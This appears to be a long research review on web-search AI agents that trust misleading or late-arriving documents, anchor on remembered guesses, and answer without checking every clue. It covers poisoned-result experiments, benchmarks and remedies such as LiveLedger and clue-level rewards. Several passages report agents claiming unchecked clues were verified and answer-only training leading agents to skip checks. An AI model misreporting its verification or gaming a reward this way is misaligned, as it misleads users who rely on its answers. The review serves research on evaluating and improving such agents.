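The order and hypothesis tests each ask for a single fact, such as who directed a symposium. Every relevant document gives either the right name or the wrong one, so no candidate fits some clues and fails others. The tests therefore provide only indirect evidence about multi-clue questions. An agent that doesn't open documents that contradict its answer about one fact will probably do the same for a clue, but Xiao and Yu did not measure this. The dead-end questions have several steps, but these form a chain, like sequential clues.

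Pagadala and colleagues found smaller effects on real multi-clue questions. In runs on 100 questions, a wrong hint presented as the assistant's tentative guess raised the share of answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy went from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. Repeating the same test on Qwen3.5 moved its accuracy by four points, so its three-point drop may be noise. The agents usually got these hard questions wrong even without the hint, and the hint seems mainly to have changed which wrong answer they gave.

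Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that repeated the hint, eight had a page containing the right answer in their search results, but only three opened it. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that repeated the hint retrieved such a page.

The same researchers also tested the opposite of a misleading first result, placing a page with the right answer at the top of the agent's first search results. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance. Both agents still did not open the decisive pages in more than half of their runs. The sample was only 25 or 26 questions per agent, and the researchers added the page even where an ordinary search would not have found it, so the experiment changed more than the order of results.

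A misleading start can also affect longer research tasks. *DeepRewind* (2026) started a GPT-4o agent with one of several competing beliefs. The agent's results improved when it started from the most plausible alternative but got much worse when it started from the least plausible one, and later evidence overturned 46.4% of the intermediate conclusions it had accepted.

### One document that says every condition is met

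*DRNOISE* (2026) tests a situation closer to the failure in multi-clue questions. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a given date and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from certificates, delivery logs and similar records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same supplier. Each task also has a second version, in which the collection includes one short report that states a false answer.

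That one document cut accuracy from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 88.7% to 1.0%, and Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 from 82.0% to 1.0%. In ten of the tasks, the answer is a branch or site that must meet several criteria. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek and MiMo solved nine or ten of these without the false report and none with it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash solved ten without it and seven with it.

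GPT-5.4 also searched less when the false report was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It retrieved a complete set of supporting records in 16 of its 100 runs, compared with 45 without the report. These results suggest premature stopping, but some runs ended in a wrong answer even after a full search. In one run, the agent made nine searches and found enough to identify the right supplier. It also twice saw records showing that Rook Machining, the supplier named in the report, had made a delivery at 12:06 that was due at 11:30, but it still answered Rook Machining.

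When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records directly, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly despite the false report. As in Xiao and Yu's test, most of the damage disappeared once the model no longer had to find the evidence, so it could evidently do the reasoning, at least when given the records.

This failure differs from accepting a partial match because the agent in *DRNOISE* has a source that describes its candidate as meeting every condition, whereas the agent in the novelist example had no evidence for two of its clues. The *DRNOISE* agent's mistake is to trust that source over the records. A clue-by-clue audit could pass such an answer if it only checked whether some page supported each clue.

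### A false article at the top of the results

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested agents on questions about invented worlds with thousands of articles. In one condition, a false article appeared as the top result of the first search, but every true article remained available. The agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls, so tight limits on searching can't explain the results.

| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
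|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 averaged about the same number of calls in both conditions (6.45 and 6.61), so conflicting sources did not lead it to search further. On a sample of 50 questions, people using the same search tool answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions could still be solved. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

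Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that the agents trusted the article because it came first. However, they added a document to the results instead of moving one, and they did not test it lower on the page, so the same article in fifth place might have done as much harm.

### Rank and timing in longer research

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the position of misleading documents in search results. Its test, MisKnow-Agent, gives research agents 100 report-writing tasks and adds the misleading documents to their search results. The study ran two research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. No report adopted the false conclusion when the misleading documents were absent, but 54.7% did when a single one was added.

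The position of the misleading documents in the list of results hardly mattered. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when these documents came first, 65.5% when they were spread through the list and 64.5% when they came last.

This seems to contradict the large order effects that Xiao and Yu found, but differences between the tests could explain it. Xiao and Yu's agents could open only two documents after their first search, so the document ranked first made up much of what they read. The agents in MisKnow-Agent had no such limit and received about ten results per search. Xiao and Yu also swapped two documents that contradicted each other. In MisKnow-Agent, some of the false conclusions concerned nonexistent methods or findings, which few ordinary pages would directly contradict, whatever their rank.

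The stage of the research made a much bigger difference.

| When the misleading documents appeared | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| In the first search | 40.5% |
| During later searches | 44.2% |
| In the last search before writing | 85.5% |

Misleading evidence did the most harm when it arrived last, so agents don't simply give the most weight to what they read first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that further research gives an agent the chance to find evidence against an early falsehood, or to displace it with other material. WebThinker's results fit this account. It adopted the false conclusion in 27.7% of reports when the misleading documents came in the first search and in 87.7% when they came in the last one. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the models also give extra weight to whatever they read most recently.

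This pattern is hard to reconcile with the Anchor Effect, the preference for early pages that Zhan and colleagues described. Both findings could be true if agents take most of a report's content from early pages but also add a direct, confident conclusion from a late page without checking it.

The agents' models could recognise the false documents. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search had each judged it misleading, and those five included all three of the agents' models.

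## When the first candidate comes from the model's memory

In the experiments with suggested answers and false articles, the wrong name came from outside the agent. An agent can also come up with a candidate before searching. A language model's training text includes biographies, reviews and film credits, so the clues in a question may be enough for it to produce a name.

In the invented example, a model that had seen the novelist's biography in training could guess the name in its first thought, then search for that name together with "literary prize". It would then be looking for pages that link one person to the clues rather than for people who fit them. Searching for each clue may be enough to complete the task if the guess is right, but the name in the query affects the results even when the guess is wrong. *FVA-RAG* (2025), which proposes a method of deliberately looking for contrary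 evidence, argues that search systems that rank pages by similarity of meaning tend to favour pages that agree with the query's premise. In the graphs by Sang and colleagues, such a guess would appear as an arrow from memory.

### How much models can answer without searching

In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp questions without search tools, allowing four attempts per question. The share of questions a model got right at least once ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. With search, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 points and MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5, which left them about three points apart.

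The test made guessing easy. One right answer in four attempts was enough, and the instructions told the models to commit once they had a candidate that "fits most clues", in effect to accept a partial match. A right guess also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have combined facts from ordinary pages, or it may have seen one of the leaked BrowseComp answers in training.

*DeepStress* (2026), which tests agents on search results containing false information, found much less knowledge in memory. Without search, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was "almost always close to zero". The results may differ partly because the studies used different models and instructions, and because Fan and colleagues allowed four attempts.

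### Searching when the supporting pages are missing

Fan and colleagues then removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. The agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant or misleading pages. The table shows the share of questions that each model got right at least once in four attempts.

| Model | No search | Search without supporting pages |
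|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

Every model did worse with this search than with no search. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and go wrong when the results don't confirm them.

However, the agents dropped most of the right answers or never settled on them, so the result doesn't suggest that they cling to whatever they remember. If they had kept their first guesses regardless of the search results, they would have scored about as well as they did without search. Misleading pages may have drawn them to other candidates. Some agents may also have declined to answer, which is reasonable after a search that finds no support but counts as a failure here. The instructions may have encouraged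 this, since the prompt without search called for a best guess, while the default prompt for search runs included an instruction to avoid unsupported speculation.

For every model the researchers tested, more than half of the agents' queries used information that first appeared in the model's reasoning, and the share exceeded 60% in later rounds. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

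A query that starts from the model's reasoning may be a sound test of a candidate. A conclusion the agent draws by combining two pages would also appear first in its reasoning. The low use of evidence is more worrying, although the three-round limit excludes any evidence the agent used later.

### Questions about recent facts

To test search without help from memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions, called LiveBrowseComp. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the test. The facts come from databases of news, films, games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The researchers left out events that had received wide attention, and reviewers dropped a question if they could replace all its recent evidence with older pages.

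One question asks for a film made by two production companies, one of them named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. The film deals with diaspora and the search for home, and one artist directed it and played the lead. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

Without search, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. The next table gives accuracy with search, averaged over four attempts.

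| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
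| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The paper's abstract gives the drops in score as 25 to 40 points, but they range from 13.8 to 35.8. When Liang and colleagues ran Kimi-K2.6 on the same questions, it scored 34.0%, close to the figure here. The ranking changed less than the scores. The top three models on BrowseComp were also the top three on the new test, although DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from last place to sixth.

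All of these models have successors, and a model trained after the spring of 2026 may have learned some of the "recent" facts. The test therefore needs new questions that models can't answer from memory.

### Weak search or harder questions

Scores could have fallen because agents search badly when they can't guess, or because the new questions are harder. To check the difficulty, Fan and colleagues asked people who had not written the questions to solve some from each test using web search, and to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time on both.

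This is useful evidence that the new questions are not much harder for people, but the paper doesn't report how many people or questions the comparison included. The new questions could still be harder for agents, because the search service that all the agents used may have covered recent, obscure pages poorly. But recency alone doesn't make questions impossible for agents. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test based on recent news, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the model, the agent software and the search budget.

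The number of answers a model could guess without search also poorly predicts how far its score fell. MiniMax M2.5 could guess about twice as many answers as GLM 5.0, but its score fell only two points further. If losing answers from memory fully explained the drops, the difference between them should have been larger.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that memory alone produces high scores. Liu, Mao and colleagues ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and looked at 366 questions on which some agents retrieved a page containing the answer and others did not. Agents that retrieved such a page were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Three of the six agents used models that had correctly guessed 22% to 26% of the answers in the four-attempt test without search.

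Memory could still have helped the agents find those pages. A model that vaguely remembers a person or place can write a better query even if it couldn't have given the answer. Liu and colleagues note that they can't separate skill at writing queries from knowledge of what to look for in their data. On recent questions, agents lose both the remembered answers and some of the background knowledge that guides their searches, so the fall in scores may show how much they depend on that knowledge to search well.

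The agents also searched for longer on the new questions. They finished many BrowseComp questions in very few turns, but they finished few LiveBrowseComp questions that quickly, and most runs took more turns. Fan and colleagues show this in charts without giving averages. The Decoder identifies the models in the charts as Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM 5.1.

Fan and colleagues interpret the short runs as quick confirmation of remembered answers and the longer ones as real exploration. But failure can also lengthen a run. Liu and colleagues found that runs with wrong answers were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as runs with right ones. Agents got more of the new questions wrong, so their runs on the new questions would probably have been longer even if they had searched the same way.

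### Replaying a model's own wrong answer

LiveBrowseComp compares different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain its results. Pagadala and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the question the same and changing only whether the conversation included the model's earlier guess. They asked four models all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions without giving them any evidence. They saved each wrong answer and later put it back in the conversation as something the model had already said.

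In the first study, the models couldn't search. The researchers gave them different sets of passages and stated the earlier answer in different ways, for 26,665 test conditions on 709 questions. "Neutral" passages were on a related topic but contained neither the right answer nor the wrong guess. "Partial" passages came from documents that supported clues in the question but didn't contain the answer. "Complete" passages included the answer.

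The table shows how often each model repeated its wrong guess after that guess had appeared earlier in the conversation as a confident statement ("The answer is" followed by the name). The last column compares accuracy on the complete passages with and without that earlier answer.

| Model | Repeated, neutral | Repeated, partial | Repeated, complete | Change in accuracy, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
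| Nemotron | 88.9% | 75.3% | 27.5% | −16.1 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0% | 35.9% | 3.0% | −2.0 points |
| Gemma 4 | 50.0% | 29.3% | 0.6% | −1.1 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 37.9% | 26.2% | 2.1% | 0.0 points |

When the passages contained the right answer, Nemotron was the only model whose earlier guess made it much less accurate. With the guess, it got 102 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it, and got 18 right that it had answered incorrectly. Its net loss in accuracy was about half the 32.9 points it lost when a user insisted on the wrong answer.

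The partial passages are closer to the middle of a real search, when an agent has found support for some clues but no page that names the answer. With these passages, even the three more reliable models repeated their wrong guess in about a quarter to a third of cases. Models repeated a tentative version of the guess less often, at rates of 12% to 18% for those three and 43% for Nemotron.

The earlier guess could also lead the model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have declined. Gemma 4 declined to answer 383 questions when it had neutral passages and no earlier guess. When the confident guess was in the conversation, it gave that wrong name on 160 of them.

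The study included only questions that a model had first gotten wrong, so it can't show how often a remembered answer is useful. It also graded only the final answers. Even the complete passages might not support every clue, so a model that gave the right name may not have checked all the clues.

### Finding, opening, accepting and reporting the evidence

To correct a wrong guess, an agent has to find a page with the right answer, open it, accept that answer and report it. In their second study, Pagadala and colleagues placed the right page at the top of the first search results or, in another version, put the decisive passages directly into the conversation. The figures below come from runs in which the model's tentative wrong guess was also in the conversation.

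| What happened | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search: right page appeared in the results | 44% | 31% |
| Ordinary search: agent opened a decisive page | 32% | 8% |
| Right page placed first: agent opened a decisive page | 36% | 46% |
| Decisive passages supplied: agent gave the right answer | 84% | 35% |

In more than half of these runs, ordinary search never returned the right page. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, raising the number of results per search from five to 20 increased the share of right pages retrieved by 8.6 percentage points. But the agents didn't open the right pages more often, and accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

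Two studies of failed runs differ on how often the main problem is finding the evidence, partly because they classify failures differently. Liu and colleagues found that five of the six agents they tested never retrieved a page containing the answer in 52% to 64% of their failures. Liang and colleagues blamed missing searches for only 22.8% of the failures they examined. If an agent settles on the wrong person and never finds a page about the right one, Liu and colleagues count a failure to find evidence, while Liang and colleagues may blame the early choice. In Liang and colleagues' data, the right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25% of failures, so the two studies are closer than they first seem.

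When agents didn't open the top-ranked page, they could still see its title and a 500-character preview. That may sometimes have been enough, but accuracy was much higher when the researchers supplied the passages.

Supplying the decisive passages instead of neutral ones raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Compared with ordinary search, the gains were 57.1 and 26.0 points. These figures are averages over runs with and without the wrong guess. When the agents gave an answer in the required format, it was usually right (44 of 46 for Qwen3.5 and 21 of 26 for Nemotron).

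In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the decisive passages from the start but kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds, then returned no answer. Without search tools, it had answered 89% of the same questions correctly from the same passages. The scoring program rejected some other answers only because Nemotron had put the answer line in bold. Correcting this added just two right answers in runs with the wrong guess and two in runs without it.

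The sample was small, and the researchers had turned off both models' thinking mode, so the percentages may not apply to other agents.

### When guessing first is efficient

Starting with a guess can be reasonable because BrowseComp-style answers are meant to be easier to confirm than to find. A model that remembers a likely answer can skip most of the search.

Suppose, for illustration, that finding the novelist from scratch takes 50 searches, while checking a candidate takes one search for each of the five clues. If each check exposes a wrong candidate nine times in ten, an agent needs about 1.1 checks on average to reject a wrong guess. Let p be the probability that the guess is right. If the agent starts from scratch after rejecting a guess, the expected number of searches is

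5p + (1 − p)(1.1 + 50)

This is less than 50 whenever p is above about 2.4%. Guessing first can therefore save work even if most guesses are wrong.

Starting from a remembered candidate saves work only if the agent still checks every clue. If the port city and the pharmacy training led the model to a writer, finding that the writer matches them adds as little evidence as matching clues already used in a search query. The agent still has to check the late first novel, the prize and the sibling.

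A right guess can make a search agent more accurate. In Pagadala and colleagues' runs on 100 questions, putting the right answer in the conversation as a hint raised accuracy from 29% to 46% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 34% for Nemotron. Qwen3.5 also made about two fewer searches per question. But even with the answer in the conversation, both agents got more than half of the questions wrong, so a right guess helps only if the agent can recognise that it is right and report it.

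Memory can also mislead an agent about facts that the question never mentions. *BlindToChange* (2026), a study of how agents handle changes in the world, found that they rely on outdated assumptions. An agent asked to recommend a speaker might suggest someone who has since died. To catch this, it would have to notice that it is assuming the person is alive, then check this for every candidate. The study suggests saving effort by checking the facts most likely to have changed since the model was trained.

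Two questions from Liu and colleagues' study show how committing early to a candidate can help or hurt, whether or not the candidate came from memory. In the first, the task was to find a detail about a project connected with a 2020 article's author. GLM 5.1 settled on the people involved, checked them against the clues and solved the question in 19 turns. Kimi-K2.6 kept trying new ideas and failed after 90 turns. In the second, the task was to name the official bird of a state, given clues about its capital, population growth and governor. Kimi-K2.6 went through American states one by one and, after 37 searches, correctly answered "mountain bluebird", the bird of Idaho. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand and explained away the clues that didn't fit. After 38 searches, it wrongly answered "Himalayan monal".

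## Adding checks within the same search run

In the question about the official bird, GLM 5.1 explained away the clues that did not fit Uttarakhand. A list that marked those clues as failed might have made them harder to dismiss. The prompt can require such a list. Under the BrowseComp prompt in *Slipstream* (2026), the agent must turn the clues into a checklist before it searches. Before answering, it must verify every item or rule it out with documented evidence.

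But the agent fills in this checklist itself, so it can tick a clue it never checked, much as the agent in the novelist example declared that all five clues fitted. Ko and colleagues propose a remedy called LiveLedger, which tracks the clues in a separate step after every search.

### How LiveLedger works

LiveLedger uses the same kind of table as the Epistemic Ledger, but the agent sees it during the run. Each turn has four steps:

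1. The agent writes a thought and runs a search or opens a page, as usual.
2. A model call compares the new results with the list of clues. It adds any new candidates and updates the evidence entries, which are again satisfied, refuted or unknown.
3. The updated table joins the text from which the agent generates its next thought.
4. The agent decides what to do next. Its instructions tell it to search for clues that are still unknown, to reject a candidate with a refuted clue, and to answer only when one candidate satisfies every clue.

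The table records only the evidence, because at that point the agent has not yet written what it makes of the new results.

In the novelist example, the table would have shown three clues as satisfied after the first search, and the prize and the sibling as unknown. The agent would then have had to look for both. If no page mentioned the sibling, the agent would have kept searching, because the rule doesn't let it give an answer and say that one clue is unconfirmed.

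Ko and colleagues tested LiveLedger on the same 215 questions as before. In the two ReAct agents, the model that searched also updated the table. Tongyi DeepResearch couldn't do this reliably because its training had made its behavior rigid, so gpt-oss-20b updated the table instead and attached it to the search results.

### Results with and without the ledger

The last row of the table shows a comparison method that forces the agent to take extra turns but gives it no ledger.

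| Agent | Right answers | Underverified answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch with LiveLedger | 56.7% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 51.4% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b, with LiveLedger | 36.3% → 41.4% | 62.8% → 57.7% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b, with LiveLedger | 39.1% → 50.7% | 76.3% → 49.8% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b, with forced extra turns | 39.1% → 41.3% | 76.3% → 52.9% |

The larger ReAct agent gained the most. It got about 25 more questions right. Its share of underverified answers fell by 26.5 percentage points, and its share of answers that were both right and fully verified rose from 17% to about a third.

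Tongyi DeepResearch got only about five more questions right and gave one or two fewer underverified answers, which could easily be chance. It had less room to improve, a smaller model maintained its table, and Tongyi DeepResearch had never learned to use one. The experiment doesn't show which of these, if any, limited the gain.

Half of the larger agent's answers were still underverified, even though its instructions were not to answer until it had verified every clue. The agent must often have broken this rule, run out of turns, or relied on a mistaken entry in the table.

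The fall in underverified answers may also be smaller than it looks. With the larger agent, gpt-oss-120b both kept the table during the run and judged the finished run. A page that misled it the first time could mislead it again, and the answer would then count as verified. But such errors explained only two of the 37 cases in Ko and colleagues' manual review.

The accuracy figures don't depend on that judge, but they count 24 correct answers from that review as wrong because the reference answers don't include them. Counting them as correct would raise the larger agent's accuracy from 50.7% to about 62%. Nobody similarly reviewed the answers it gave without LiveLedger, so the true gain could be larger or smaller than 11.6 points.

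### Extra turns without a ledger

LiveLedger makes additional model calls, so Ko and colleagues also tested another way to use more computing power. When the larger ReAct agent tried to answer, they blocked the answer and added a line to its reasoning, worded as the agent's own thought, to wait and check whether it had verified all the clues. They did this up to three times per question.

This reminder cut the share of underverified answers almost as much as LiveLedger did, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. It mainly helped the agent find the missing evidence for answers that were already right. A reminder and more time may therefore provide most of the benefit if the aim is only to back up a correct answer, but correcting a wrong one requires the agent to consider a different candidate.

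Lee and colleagues' account of candidate capture suggests that extra turns might not help, because they may only bring up more pages about the candidate the agent has already chosen. LiveLedger keeps the other candidates visible to the agent and tells it to move on when the current one fails a clue.

Ko and colleagues tried to measure this by dividing the number of different candidates an agent considered by the number of turns it took. This ratio rose with LiveLedger, nearly doubling for the smaller ReAct agent, and fell with forced turns. But the ratio depends on the length of the run. An agent that considers four candidates in 40 turns scores 0.10. If it then takes 27 more turns and considers a fifth candidate, its score drops to 0.07, although it has explored more. Forced turns added an average of 26.7 turns per question, while LiveLedger shortened the runs, so the changes in run length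 alone would have moved the ratio in the reported directions.

Shorter runs don't necessarily make LiveLedger cheaper either, because every turn includes an extra call to update the table.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of LiveLedger helps, because the agent received both a table and a strict rule about when to answer. Researchers would have to test each separately to find out.

### Which failures became less common

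LiveLedger had the clearest effect on premature exit, where the agent answers without addressing every clue. The table also shows stagnation, where a run ends with a clue still open after three steps without progress. Ko and colleagues give two slightly different figures for the larger ReAct agent.

| Agent | Premature exit | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 33% → 32% | 40% → 32% |
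| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b | 55% → 45% | 34% → 42% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 60% → 33% or 35% | 56% → 40% or 41% |

Of the smaller ReAct agent's runs that had ended in premature exit, 34 showed no failure with LiveLedger, but 29 ended in stagnation instead. This is a natural result when an agent is told not to answer yet but has no other search to try.

The smaller agent also made more bare assertions, claiming without evidence that a clue was met, and overlooked slightly more refutations. Ko and colleagues suspect that short search snippets partly caused this, because they can contain the right keywords but leave out the context. In the larger agent, overlooked refutations fell from 10% to 7%. A ledger therefore seems to help only to the extent that the models can fill it in correctly and act on it.

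### Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence

An instruction is much easier to add than a ledger. In their test where the user makes a wrong suggestion, Xiao and Yu added one of two sentences to the agent's instructions. "Seek disconfirming" was an instruction to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. "Read both sides" was an instruction to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen.

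The table compares runs with each instruction with runs that had the same wrong suggestion but no instruction. All figures are changes in percentage points. "Opened" is the share of runs in which the agent opened a document supporting the right answer.

| Model | Seek disconfirming: opened | Seek disconfirming: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
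| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

The two GPT-5.6 models had failed at retrieval. When instructed to seek disconfirming evidence, they retrieved documents supporting the right answer far more often, and Sol regained almost all of the 42 points it had lost because of the suggestion.

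Qwen3-Next improved by 23.0 points when instructed to seek disconfirming evidence, but hardly at all when instructed to read both sides. The second instruction made documents supporting the right answer appear in its search results eight points less often, and an agent can only open sources for candidates it has seen.

GLM-5 was already opening the right documents, so its gain must have come from how it used them. It gained more than the 21.2 points it had lost with the suggestion, so the instruction did more than undo the suggestion's effect. GLM-5 had declined to choose in about a fifth of its runs both with and without the suggestion, so the instruction may have led it to commit to an answer.

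MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the right documents but became less accurate. Xiao and Yu don't explain why. One possibility is that the instruction applies to whichever candidate is leading. If MiniMax's leading candidate was already correct, looking for evidence against it would have turned up the documents that support the wrong one.

The same risk applies to any agent that starts with the correct answer. Xiao and Yu tested the instructions only after a wrong suggestion, so their results don't show how often an agent would abandon a correct answer. They describe these tests as exploratory.

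Jhaveri and colleagues also got mixed results when they adapted their "opposites" prompt from the number game to the puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. The largest Qwen model's success rate rose from 57% to 86% with thinking enabled but fell from 64% to 56% without it. Unlike a test in that puzzle, a search for contrary evidence can return an incorrect document.

### Choosing what to check

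An agent that can't check everything has to decide which check would be most useful next. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied this choice in an agent that was making a business decision rather than searching for a person or work. The "constraints" were restrictions on what the agent should do, not clues to an answer.

The agent inherited six one-line notes from earlier work. According to one, a targeted discount had driven customers away and was not to be used again. A later record had withdrawn this ban, but the note still included it. The agent could look up the records behind two notes before deciding how to respond to a competitor's price cut. If it looked up the discount note, it also received the correction.

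Nakayashiki ran six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 times each on the case with the outdated ban. When the models chose both checks themselves, their decisions followed the correction in 34 of 150 runs. That number rose to 145 when Nakayashiki made sure one of the two checks covered the critical record.

The models followed the correction in all 32 runs in which they chose to look up the note containing it. In the other 118 runs, they made the right decision only twice.

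In a repeat of the experiment, guaranteeing that the models received the critical record raised correct decisions from 24 to 145 out of 150. Giving them a different record, chosen at random, raised correct decisions by only about seven percentage points, which could be chance, so receiving a record they hadn't asked for doesn't explain the gain. Ten other models showed the same pattern, going from 92 to 247 correct decisions out of 250.

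The models looked up the note in 20% of runs when it stated the ban and in 67% when Nakayashiki replaced the ban with neutral text. They seemed to treat the ban as settled, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason for the difference.

A real agent wouldn't know in advance which record was critical. Nakayashiki therefore gave the models a general rule to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the options. In a version with three such notes, one of them out of date, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A rule to prefer the oldest notes made no difference.

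The rule directed the models to bans in general, not specifically to outdated ones. With two checks and three bans, a random choice among the bans would have found the outdated one two times in three. With one check, the models found it in 43.7% of runs, compared with 33% for a random choice. The outdated ban also happened to concern the most tempting option, so it was the natural one to look up.

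The nearest equivalent for a search agent would be to spend its next search on the unchecked prize clue instead of confirming the pharmacy training again. Nakayashiki's results suggest that this choice could matter a lot when few checks are available. With four checks instead of two, the models looked up the critical note in 89% of runs without any rule. But each lookup in this experiment always returned the relevant record, whereas a search for a novelist's sibling may return nothing useful.

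### Training with a reward for each clue

Ledgers and instructions have to be included in every run, whereas training could lead a model to check routinely without them. But in the study by Jhaveri and colleagues, training on the number game helped less with the machine puzzle than a prompt written for that puzzle did.

Developers commonly train search agents with a reward that depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer with evidence for every clue. The agent attempts a question several times, and training makes every step in the correct attempts more likely and every step in the incorrect ones less likely.

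Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, changed the reward so that evidence counts as well. A language model first splits each training question into single facts, which serve as its clues. A clue earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- The final answer names everyone and everything the clue refers to.
- The pages cited in the answer support the clue.
- The clue connects to the answer, either directly or through other supported clues.

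A wrong answer earns nothing. A right answer earns

0.7 + 0.3 × (s / s*)

where s is the share of clues that pass all three tests and s* is the highest share in any attempt at the same question. Suppose two attempts are right, one with support for four of ten clues and the other with support for eight, and no attempt does better. The first earns 0.85 and the second earns 1.

To see what the agents had learned, Zhang and colleagues looked at BrowseComp questions that every version of their 30-billion-parameter agent had answered correctly. These questions had 10.1 clues on average.

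| Training | Clues that passed all three tests |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.5 |
| Reward for the answer only | 4.0 |
| Reward for the answer and the clues | 5.2 |

Training on the answer alone made the agent support fewer clues, even on questions it got right. This is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary training can encourage agents to skip checks. The clue reward reversed this decline, but the agent still left about half of the clues without connected, cited support. It may have found evidence for some of those clues during the run without citing it.

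The clue reward also raised accuracy. When allowed long runs, the agent answered 24.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 18.9% after training on the answer alone.

Accuracy depended on the details of the reward. A smaller agent reached 14.7% accuracy when trained on the answer alone and 17.5% with the full clue reward. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the test that clues must connect to the answer, accuracy fell to 15.1%, because the agent learned to collect things that fitted single clues but were unrelated to its answer. When they also rewarded clues in wrong attempts, accuracy fell to 13.3%. That change rewarded the agent for supporting several clues even when its answer was the wrong person.

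### Crediting the search that found the evidence

The clue reward still gives one score to a whole attempt, so a useless search in a good attempt is rewarded as much as the search that found the decisive page. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that 83.5% of steps in right attempts produced no evidence for the facts the question required, while 7% of steps in wrong attempts did produce some.

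STAMP adjusts training for individual steps:

1. After an attempt, a language model checks which of the pages cited in the answer support the facts needed to solve the question. The training data include a map of these facts, which the agent never sees.
2. The method finds the step at which each supporting page first appeared, for example as a search result.
3. That step receives a credit of 0.03 for each fact. If several pages support the same fact, they share the credit. No step can receive more than 0.10.
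4. Training then adjusts the weight of the step according to its credit.

If A is the attempt's score relative to the other attempts at the same question and c is the step's credit, the new weight is

A × (1 + c) when A is positive

A × (1 − c) when A is negative

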